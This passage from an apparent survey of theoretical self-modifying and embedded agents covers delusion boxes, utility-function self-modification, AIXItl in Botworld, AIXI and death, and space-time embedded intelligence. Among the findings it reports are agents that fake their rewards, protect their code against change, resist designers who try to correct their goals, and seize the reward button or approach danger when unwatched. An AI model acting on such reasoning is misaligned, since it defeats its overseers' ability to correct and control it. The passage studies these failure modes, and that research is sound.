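| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future cycles | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Fakes the observations that count as success |
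| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids using it consistently |

Each cycle of delay halves the value of success for the goal-seeking agent. If it needs five cycles to reach the goal but only one to fake it, it uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent can avoid nearly all errors by having the box print the same symbol forever. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent needs to change only the reward part of its percept.

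The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because a sequence it wrote cannot rule out any hypothesis about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to the real world. It behaves as intended, but an agent that only seeks knowledge is of little use to a designer who wants a robot to clean a house. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

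*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a remedy that extends beyond knowledge-seeking agents. The agent learns a model of its environment and computes utility from the state of that model instead of from its observations. In one example, the agent has to match a variable that takes a new random value every fourth cycle and otherwise stays the same. It can predict the variable in three cycles out of four and has to guess in the other, so it succeeds in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of cycles. If it uses a delusion box to fake its observations, it can no longer see the variable, and its success rate falls to 50%. The fake observations don't raise its utility because the utility function refers to the variable itself.

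For this to work, the designer must describe the variable in a way that fits the model the agent will later learn. Hibbard acknowledges that this is impossible for arbitrary environments and supports the approach with two examples rather than a general proof. He also notes that an agent that can predict a deterministic environment perfectly has no reason to keep observing it.

### From seeking reward to survival

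In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The agent still proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program runs next. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code matches its initial code and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a case with only two possible programs, the reward-seeking agent and a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. As long as the reward-seeking agent keeps its code, it can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle. Once the environment turns it into the simpleton, the reward is 0. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of cycles in which its code is intact, which is also the survival agent's total utility. If both agents know their environment, they choose the same actions.

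With the box, the agent no longer has any reason to do the original task, except where the task helps to protect the code. It can still watch for threats because it leaves the rest of its percepts unchanged. The Simpleton Gambit would no longer tempt it, since nobody can offer more than the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau expect that an agent which has to learn about its environment will eventually behave in much the same way, but they do not prove it. The result also depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reward would be the same with either program, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

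The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent also needs to keep its code, but it cannot detect approaching danger while it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent must survive to keep learning, but it isn't equivalent to a survival agent because it assigns no value to survival alone.

Even a pure survival agent can become too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0. An agent that considers this environment likely enough will never take action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger has passed.

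### Why policies need names

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove general results about which modifications an agent will choose. In their model, each action consists of a world action, such as a chess move, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy stays as it is. The names could be computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy.

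The model needs names because there are too many policies for each to be available as an action. A policy specifies what to do after every history, and histories now include the agent's earlier choices of policy. If every policy had a name and there were at least two world actions, we could define a policy D whose second world action depends on the name chosen in the first cycle. If that name was p, D takes a different world action from the one policy p would take after the same history. D therefore differs from every named policy, which contradicts the assumption that every policy has a name. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting, since the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. The agent can still act optimally, because we can always add a name for an optimal policy.

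In another version of the model, an action selects the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. A utility function gives every history a number from 0 to 1. The reward in the latest percept is one example, but utility can also depend on the agent's actions. Each cycle's utility counts γ times as much as the previous cycle's, where γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

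### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future cycle with the utility function it will have by then.
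- An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy that will actually be in place.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per cycle on average while it tries to win. If it enters the command, it still earns 0.5 in the current cycle, but then it stops caring about chess and earns 0. The three agents would calculate these values:

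| Agent | Keep the goal | Change it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to choose the utility function that returns 1, because this gives the highest possible total in any environment. Its chess moves then no longer matter to it, and in the worst case it cares only about staying in operation with its new utility function, much like the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box. The box, however, changes the agent's percepts, while the command changes how the agent evaluates them.

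By the corresponding theorem, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It might therefore damage its own program by accident, because its value calculations don't reflect the damage. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense when they are designed on the dualistic assumption that actions never affect the agent itself.

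The realistic agent keeps its goal. If its initial policy is optimal, then in every later cycle, whatever policy is in place chooses an action at least as good as the initial policy's, as measured by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time:

1. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some percept.
2. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected utility of selecting the successor.
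3. The initial policy would choose well after every percept, so selecting it instead would have a higher value.
4. The current policy therefore doesn't select the flawed successor. Whatever it does select also chooses optimally, and the argument can start again from there.

The theorem covers only situations that can arise from the agent's own actions, so a successor may have terrible plans for a situation that the agent will never enter.

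### Hibbard's weaker result

Hibbard had already proved that an agent with this kind of foresight need not change its policy or utility function. In his model, a policy returns both an action and the next policy, and the agent picks the pair with the highest value. He adds the rule that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. An optimal policy therefore always selects itself, because it would not be optimal if another policy were strictly better.

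Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The same would be true of an ignorant agent, for which every self-modification is a tie. Hibbard's rule would protect that agent only because it breaks every tie in favour of no change. The later theorem shows that a realistic agent's changes are harmless however it breaks ties.

### What a realistic agent may still do

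A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if that function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may remove the learning mechanism. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore at random, because random actions usually lower expected utility. Without that rule, the agent may settle on a mistaken view of its environment.

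The theorem doesn't rule out the delusion box either. If the original utility function is the latest reward, a realistic agent has a strong incentive to set the reward to 1. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about a chess agent, which might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report wins. They also assume that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how. A real agent would have to learn this.

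### Why learning and speed do not count

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state, updates it after every reward, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After a thousand cycles it may act very differently in a state it has seen before, which looks like a change of policy.

An agent that works out its table from the history so far and then uses it is not modifying itself by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because that whole procedure is a single policy that never changes. Hibbard makes a related point about predictions. An agent already improves its model of the environment by learning from its history, without self-modification, so his proposition does not imply that the model never improves.

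A rewrite that only makes the program faster doesn't change the policy, because two programs that always give the same output implement the same policy. Everitt and colleagues think such rewrites can be beneficial, which is one of their reasons for not punishing all self-modification. But their model, like Hutter's loop, gives the faster program no extra value. A realistic agent is therefore indifferent to the rewrite, and Hibbard's agent, which requires a strict improvement, would never make it. In Zimmermann and colleagues' model, where the agent and environment share a clock, the same rewrite is a clear case of self-improvement.

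Everitt and colleagues also show that even a real change of policy adds no new behaviour. Their policies are deterministic, so the percepts so far determine which policies the agent has selected and which one is now in place. A single fixed policy can reconstruct this sequence and take the same world action, so it produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities and has the same value. Self-modification can therefore help an agent only through something the model leaves out, such as computing time.

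### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but allow the agent's initial choice to fall short of the best available value by up to ε. They prove that the policy in place in cycle t may then lose, on average, as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

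The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ in the future value available from cycle t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can accept a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at cycle t. The second term is the maximum total utility, which is the most the agent can lose.

To show that an agent can come close to this bound, Tětek and colleagues describe an environment in which action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 earns nothing. The agent has a long series of policies, each of which selects the next. The early policies take action 1, and from some point on, all the later ones take action 0. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the first 66 policies can take action 1. Everything after that is worth less than 0.01 of the initial total of 10, so the first policy is within its margin of error:

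| Cycle | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, the maximum |

An agent with a lower γ gives less weight to the future and can deteriorate faster. If γ is 0.5, the bound reaches its maximum of 2 by cycle 9.

Other imperfections don't build up this way. Suppose the agent always makes the best choice given its own knowledge, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 in each cycle. With γ at 0.9, its loss is at most 0.2, however long it runs. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. Discounting the future too steeply also causes a loss that doesn't grow. In all three cases the agent never selects a successor that looks worse by its own standards, so its mistakes stay the same size.

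Tětek and colleagues contrast the self-modifying agent with a fixed agent that stays within ε of the best value after every history. This assumption accounts for much of the difference between the two agents. Without it, a fixed policy could also take action 1 for 66 cycles and action 0 from then on, and it would lose just as much. If an agent uses the same decision procedure throughout, a bound on the procedure's error still holds in cycle 67. Once the agent can replace the procedure, a small error at the start no longer guarantees a bounded error later.

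How much the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about cycle 67, they have lost only 0.01. If they care about the long run and introduced γ to make planning easier, they may lose almost everything. The result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent.

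Setting ε to 0 gives Everitt and colleagues' theorem, but only "almost surely", meaning that it could fail for percept sequences with probability 0. Both papers assume that every percept has positive probability, so the exception never applies to a finite sequence.

### When is it still the same agent?

Ring and Orseau's survival agent counts as surviving only if its code is exactly the same. Everitt and colleagues compare policies, and their theorem is about whether the agent continues to serve its original goal. These criteria can give different answers about the same change:

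| Change | Same code? | Same policy? | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning updates its table | Yes, if the table counts as data | Yes | Yes |
| A program speeds up a subroutine | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chess agent starts using a better search method | No | No | Yes |
| A chess agent changes its utility to "always 1" | No | No | No |

A survival agent would resist even the faster subroutine. A realistic agent compares futures by its current utility function, so it doesn't need a criterion of identity. It would hand control to an unrelated program if that program served the goal better.

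Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens if an agent can also change the tests by which it recognizes itself. For ordinary software, external version records and cryptographic signatures can be used to determine whether a program is still the same. Perrier argues that identity always needs something that the modification leaves unchanged. In his account, a Gödel machine has a fixed background for its proofs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed benchmarks.

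Suppose an agent identifies itself by its score on 100 questions, and an update changes both its code and the questions. Its score on the old questions falls from 90 to 40, but it scores 90 on the new ones. It is then a different agent by the old test but the same agent by the new one. Perrier concludes that the identity of such a system depends on which standard we hold fixed.

In his formal argument, he represents updates, tests and self-descriptions as linear operations on the system's states. He shows that if the order of updating and testing matters, the order of updating and self-description usually matters too, because the self-description relies on the tests. In that case, an agent that describes itself after an update will generally get a different result from one that updates its old description.

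The algebra doesn't fully support Perrier's broader claim that no unconditional identity remains. It allows exceptions in which the differences cancel out, and it restricts the features that could stay constant without excluding them all. For example, an agent still descends from the original program through a series of updates, however many of its tests it rewrites. But if an agent copies itself and the two copies then change in different ways, both descend from the original. Perrier points out that only a rule from outside the system can determine which of them, if either, is the same agent.

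## AIXItl run on a robot in Botworld

In Everitt and colleagues' model, agents have an action for choosing their next program. AIXItl has no such action. In each cycle, it follows whichever of its bounded programs has the highest proven rating. Lacking the action is a disadvantage in Botworld, a simulated world where an agent's program is an object that other agents can read, but not in Hutter's loop, where the environment responds only to actions.

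MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released Botworld in 2014 with a technical report by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. *Exploring Botworld* explains that they wanted to put formal models of agents into awkward situations, such as having their source code read, and find out where the models fail. They did not intend Botworld for programming contests.

### A grid of robots that can read each other

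Botworld is a grid of cells that changes in discrete steps. Each cell is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Robots can move, pick up and drop items, build new robots from parts, and take apart robots that have no shields. A player's score is the value of everything robots are holding in the player's home square when the game ends.

Every robot contains a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the latest input and register 2 the robot's next command. In each step, Botworld carries out all the commands and gives each robot a record of what happened in its square as input. The register machines then run for a limited number of ticks and write their next commands. A faster processor gets more ticks per step, so computing time matters, as it does for the Gödel machine.

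A robot can also use its turn to inspect another robot in the same square, which reveals the exact contents of that robot's registers. To show why this matters, Soares and Fallenstein describe a robot that rewards only robots whose program is "do nothing ever". A robot that runs a complicated program and decides to do nothing behaves the same way but gets no reward.

Botworld still has a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, since registers are not made of anything smaller. But other robots can read a robot's registers and can destroy it. Real computers are less separate from their surroundings. Heat from a desk lamp can change the contents of memory, and a computer also gives off heat. Botworld leaves out both effects to keep the problem manageable.

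### Trading $1 for $100

Soares's precommitment game takes place in two squares and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left square, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right square with cargo worth $100 and enough shields that Rob cannot destroy it in time.

Omega will drop its cargo in step 3 if Rob is certain to drop its own cargo in the same step. Simulating a program as large as AIXItl would take too much computation, so Omega just looks at Rob's first eight registers. Among other things, they must contain the following:

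- Register 3 is empty.
- Register 4 contains the command to drop the cargo.
- Register 5 contains a loop that waits for the next step and then runs register 6.
- Register 6 copies the command from register 4 to the output and then runs register 7.
- Register 7 waits for another step and then runs any program Rob likes.

Anyone who reads these registers can see that Rob will drop its cargo, without knowing anything about the rest of its memory. The test may reject some robots that would have kept their side of the bargain, but it should never accept one that would not. A robot that passes it can make the trade:

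| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Waits |
| 2 | Waits, with the required code in its registers | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Picks up the $100 cargo | Can pick up the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Moves left and ends the game with $100 | |

*Exploring Botworld* points to a short program, included with the game, that does this. The program is a fixed list of moves. It learns nothing and would be useless in any other game.

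Suppose Rob runs AIXItl. Rob's input register serves as AIXItl's input channel, and his output register serves as its output channel. The reward is the value of the cargo in the home square at the end of the game, provided Rob is there. The game repeats many times to give AIXItl time to learn the rules, and Rob's registers keep their contents from one game to the next.

AIXItl might eventually try the same five commands as the winning program. It moves right in step 1 and waits in step 2, but Omega finds AIXItl's code in the registers instead of the code Omega requires. In step 3, Rob drops its $1 cargo and Omega keeps the $100, so the only thing worth picking up in step 4 is the cargo Rob just dropped. AIXItl can never do better than stay at home with its $1, however large it is and however long it trains. Soares adds that the same would be true of AIXI in a version of Botworld that could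 run it.

### Same actions, different reward

AIXItl could inspect Omega's program and predict perfectly that Omega will keep the $100. It still loses, because nothing it can write to its output register will change this.

In Hutter's loop, an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions, so two programs with the same policy always do equally well. This assumption fails in the precommitment game, where two programs can give the same five commands and end up $100 apart. Soares describes AIXItl's source code as a second output that AIXItl does not control.

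This also limits what Hutter's theorem about AIXItl means in practice. The theorem compares AIXItl with other bounded programs that all run outside the environment, so nobody in it can see how they work. The Legg–Hutter score Υ relies on the same assumption, since it rates policies rather than programs.

AIXItl has this problem even when Omega does not read its code. In a second example, Soares's HeatingUp game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but Rob needs a long calculation to find out how to exploit it. Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every decision, so it always heats up and gets 1, while a robot that stopped calculating for one round would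 get 2.

One commenter suggested that Rob could make the signal useless by calculating in every round and still cooperating most of the time. If Rob cooperates with probability q, Omega expects 2q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when q is above 1/2. Soares accepted that this might work against some versions of Omega. It does not work against the version he had in mind, which has visibly committed to defecting against any hot robot.

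### Is the game unfair?

For any agent, one can design a game that it loses. Leike and Hutter did this to show that no program can compute AIXI's policy. Soares replies that his game does not single out AIXItl, because Omega would trade with any robot that put the right code in its registers. He thinks a sufficiently rational agent should be able to do that.

Another objection is that people could not win either, because nobody can turn their own brain into a fixed list of commands for two turns and then turn it back. Soares answers that human limits are no reason to accept the same limits in an ideal agent. This seems right, since Hutter presented AIXItl as better than every comparable program, not as a model of people.

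AIXItl could also win if it stayed outside Botworld and wrote Rob's program. Each complete game would then be one cycle, with the program as AIXItl's action and the final cargo as its reward. Soares agrees, and says his point is that AIXItl does well when it designs the robot from outside but fails when it is the program inside the robot.

Some commenters blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot. A translator has to turn AIXItl's output into commands, and a bad one can make any agent fail. If the translator left out the command to move right, for example, no program could reach Omega. On this view, AIXItl needs only a translator that lets it write to all the registers.

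Soares answers that the result would no longer be AIXItl. After its first action, the robot might be running any program, even one without a model of its environment. The proofs about AIXItl assume that it will still be AIXItl in the next cycle, so they don't apply to this robot.

A more careful proposal keeps AIXItl safe inside a wrapper, which works as follows:

1. Give the complete state of the robot's machine to a "virtual" AIXItl as its percept.
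2. Treat AIXItl's action as a new program for the robot.
3. Save a backup of the machine, including AIXItl.
4. Install the new program and run it until it stops, then restore the backup.

The proposal requires a programming language in which every program halts, and the new program must have no access to the backup. This could work in the precommitment game, because Omega looks at only eight registers and the backup could be stored elsewhere. The commenter who proposed it maintained that the agent is still AIXItl, running on a more complicated machine.

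Soares's objection is weaker here than for a robot that can overwrite everything. As long as the backup always works, the virtual AIXItl continues unchanged and its guarantees hold for the programs it sends out. But this puts it outside the world again, like the AIXItl that designed Rob. The person who proposed the wrapper conceded that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and would not understand that it could die. The original problem would return if Omega required the register storing the backup to be empty.

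Alex Mennen, another commenter, raised a difficulty for any agent that starts without knowing the rules. If it could rewrite itself freely, it would probably replace itself with something useless long before it discovered what Omega wanted. The short program wins because its author knew the game. Repeating the game does not help the agent much, because Rob's registers carry over from one game to the next. A disastrous rewrite would therefore persist, which makes it a trap like the wrong door in HeavenHell. Soares left open whether someone could train a variant of AIXItl to win before it destroyed itself.

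The game therefore shows that a particular guarantee no longer holds when AIXItl becomes part of the world, but not that some other general learner would win.

### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its head?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues more broadly that AIXI and its computable variants cannot foresee their own death, care only about their inputs, and do not seek to improve themselves. He presents these criticisms as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI who suggests one patch after another.

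The first criticism is that an AIXI in a robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, using everything it remembers. It cannot represent the possibility that a blow to the robot will change how it chooses.

Xia first proposes sensors that let AIXI observe its own circuits. Bensinger replies that AIXI could then predict what the sensors would report after the anvil lands, but would still assume that its memory and its method of choosing were intact.

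Xia's next idea is to punish AIXI a little whenever it gets close to danger, such as the edge of a cliff. Bensinger sees three problems with this. AIXI would learn which dangers its trainers notice, so it might not fear one they miss. It might suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments would not stop it from finding out. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and then go to the edge when nobody is watching.

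Finally, Xia suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict an end to its percepts. Bensinger objects that these programs would have too little weight. If AIXI has only ever received zeros and ones, a program that predicts more of them needs no rule for stopping. If such a rule takes 20 bits, the program that halts starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, and nothing AIXI sees before the anvil lands can raise that proportion.

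A commenter, Cyan, expected the opposite. In a program that simulates the whole physical world, the robot is one more object that an anvil can break. Exempting the robot's computer from physics would take extra code, so the program without death should be longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, pointed out that every program AIXI considers has to treat this computer as special anyway, because it must find AIXI's percepts there and feed in AIXI's actions. Neither side calculated any program lengths, and which program is shorter could depend on the universal machine.

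Cyan also questioned whether people start out any better at this, saying that only constant supervision had kept Cyan's own children from being maimed or killed. Bensinger partly accepted the comparison. He wrote that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts with no idea of death but eventually acquires one.

Several commenters described how AIXI might learn to protect the machines it depends on. Suppose a single AIXI controls robots in several cities. Whenever a robot is destroyed, AIXI stops receiving data from that city and can no longer act there. It could learn from this to protect the remaining robots without having any concept of itself. Or AIXI might discover a computer whose outputs always match its own, change it slightly as a test, and conclude that its actions reach the world only through this computer. Bensinger replied that AIXI would regard the computer as a useful tool,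 and so would be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. But an agent can have good reason to protect a tool that it needs in order to act at all.

Watching another AIXI die would teach it less. Its own percepts would continue, and none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI.

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil to be a problem in practice, according to a comment by Wyeth on Bensinger's post. A robot with a camera can see its own arm move and read what it has just written. It would therefore form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part Bensinger is worried about.

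### Death as missing probability

The probabilities of AIXI's next percept add up to less than 1, because some programs in its mixture stop responding. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

P(death | h, a) = 1 − Σ{e} P(e | h, a)

In the interaction loop, a policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it chooses no further actions. Martin and colleagues prove that the value of every policy stays the same if we assign the missing probability to a "death state" that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. AIXI can therefore take death into account without an explicit concept of it.

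Because death is worth exactly 0, the agent's attitude to it depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent that knows its environment has ten cycles left and will get 0.4 in each. Living is worth 4 and dying now is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −6, but dying is still worth 0:

| Rewards | Live for ten cycles | Die now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 | Live |
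| Between −1 and 0 | −6 | 0 | Die |

If the agent were certain to live for ten cycles, the subtraction would lower the value of every option by 10 and leave its choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that the agent avoids certain and immediate death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, but add that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

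AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of dying. It systematically underestimates this risk because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the true chance of dying is 10% in every cycle, whatever AIXI does. AIXI considers only this environment and a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends, and it starts by giving them equal weight. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 cycles, the odds are about 0.12 to 1, and AIXI puts the risk of dying in the next cycle at about 1% instead of 10%.

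Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. Its estimate for other actions can stay high. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that it would survive, and it may go on believing that the jump would kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

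This answers part of Bensinger's first charge, because death is among AIXI's hypotheses and AIXI has a reason to avoid it when rewards are nonnegative. Bensinger had discounted halting programs in a comment because they describe the end of everything rather than a world that continues without AIXI. The proof shows that this distinction doesn't affect the choices of an agent that cares only about its own reward.

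The proof does not show that AIXI will give death enough weight before the first anvil falls. The result about survival makes this more worrying, since an AIXI that has taken many risks and been lucky will underestimate the next risk. The interpretation also does not cover damage after which the robot still receives percepts. If a blow scrambles the robot's program but not its camera, no probability is missing, and AIXI still calculates as if it will choose well afterwards.

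### Rewards and upgrades

Bensinger's second criticism is that AIXI is a "preference solipsist", because it values only its reward signal. Once it understood that people press a button to reward it, its best plan might be to seize the button and stop anyone from interfering. This plan resembles the reward-seeking agent's use of the delusion box.

A commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that an agent whose utility depends only on its sensors is beyond repair, but saw no reason to build agents based on Solomonoff's ideas that way, since their utility could depend on their model of the world instead, as in Hibbard's proposal. The criticism is therefore mainly about reward, because an agent could keep the universal prior and have a different goal.

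The third charge is that AIXI has no reason to improve itself. AIXI proper has unlimited computation and the highest possible Υ, so it has nothing to gain. AIXItl could gain, because a Botworld robot with a better processor could do more calculation in each step. But AIXItl rates each program by the reward it would earn if it ran exactly as written in every later cycle, so upgrading or damaging the processor doesn't change the rating.

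Xia suggests rewarding AIXI whenever it does something that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn which changes please its trainers, not which would improve its later decisions. Its intelligence would then help it little in finding upgrades that the trainers had not thought of.

Another commenter proposed a utility function that falls to zero if a certain computer stops working, or if certain bits change without first passing a check. An agent with this utility function would protect its hardware even if it never understood death. Someone replied that the agent probably would not drop an anvil on its head, but it would not improve itself either.

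Self-improvement might remain a problem even if AIXI could represent agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a version that can, but they consider it an open question how that version would treat recursive self-improvement, because it also has unlimited computation.

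## Agents computed inside their environment

Botworld keeps a boundary between a robot's registers and the rest of the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring, removes this boundary. Its agent is a string of bits in the world's memory, and the rules that govern the rest of the world also carry out the agent's calculations. Orseau and Ring develop this model in stages, starting from the Legg–Hutter measure.

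### Moving the agent into the environment

The Legg–Hutter measure puts no limit on computation, so an agent built to maximise it would calculate forever and never act. In 1995 Stuart Russell proposed bounded optimality, which limits the choice to programs for a given machine. Such a program runs for a fixed time in each step, say a hundredth of a second. If it has not chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program continues calculating in the next step. The best program has the highest weighted average utility over a set of environments.

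Orseau and Ring combine the two measures and let the program choose its successor, as in the Simpleton Gambit, but within fixed limits on time and memory. The program receives only the latest observation, so it can remember earlier ones only by writing them into its successor, which makes learning and self-modification the same operation.

In the space-embedded version, the environment determines the agent's successor, as in Ring and Orseau's comparison with a survival agent. The model no longer needs separate observations, since the environment can write a camera image directly into the agent's memory. But an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program.

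In the last version, the environment runs the program too. Let π₁ be the agent's initial bits and πₜ its bits at time t. The environment, ρ, gives the probability of each πₜ after everything that came before. A utility function u gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of time t. The value of a history is then:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ))

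AIXI's formula has a maximum in every cycle because the agent chooses an action in every cycle. The formula here has only one maximum, over the initial bits π₁. The environment computes everything after that, including what we would call the agent's choices. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, but note that the programmers are also part of the environment.

| Version | What determines the next program | What runs it | Limit on computation |
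|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter | The policy is fixed | An outside machine | None |
| Bounded optimality | The program | A given machine | Time and memory of that machine |
| Self-modifying and bounded | The program | An outside machine | Fixed time and memory per step |
| Space-embedded | The environment | An outside machine | None |
| Space-time-embedded | The environment | The environment | Whatever the environment provides |

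The last version also needs a maximum length for π₁, since the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit represents how many bits the programmers are prepared to write, and the agent may later exceed it.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the agent in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

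Suppose, for illustration, that gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 10% in each step, and a heart behind a wall with probability 2%. The programmers may set at most 300 cells. If every step counts equally, three designs compare as follows:

| Initial pattern | Cells | Expected steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| A heart alone | 50 | 9 |
| A heart and a builder that completes a wall after five steps | 250 | about 33 |
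| A heart and a complete wall | 400 | 49 |

The builder is the best design within the limit. Once it finishes the wall, its expected survival from then on rises to 49 steps, so the measure can show that the agent has improved and by how much. It can't show whether the agent improved itself or the environment improved it, because in this model these are two descriptions of the same event. An agent in such a world could also predict that people will give it better sensors or faster code. Orseau and Ring argue that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle.

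The ranking depends entirely on ρ and u. Orseau and Ring point out that for any reward-seeking agent, some environment recognises its code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. In the case of the heart, for example, if some inert block of cells could withstand every glider, it would get the top score without computing anything. Orseau and Ring believe their equation expresses exactly what people who build general AI are trying to achieve, but they admit that we have very little insight into ρ, which for us is the universe.

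This alone does not justify rejecting the measure, because a definition of improvement need not assume intelligence. But the equation gives almost no guidance on how to build a better agent.

Orseau and Ring also leave open how the agent should reason about itself. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself changes the world, so the agent would have to account for that too. They avoid this circularity by evaluating every initial program from outside and picking the best one, which may or may not reason about itself.

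### Trusting a successor

Fallenstein and Soares examine the question from the agent's perspective in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. AIXI assumes that it will choose well in later cycles, but an agent that regards its future self as part of the environment has to establish this.

Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that it does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it uses the fallback. The possible actions include the agent replacing itself with a new program.

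Suppose the suggester proposes a successor of the same design, with a fallback at least as good as the current one. The case for accepting it seems simple:

1. The successor will either use its own fallback or take an action that comes with a proof.
2. If it uses its fallback, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
3. If it takes another action, it has a proof that this action is at least as good.
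4. Whatever the successor's proof system proves is true.
5. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback.

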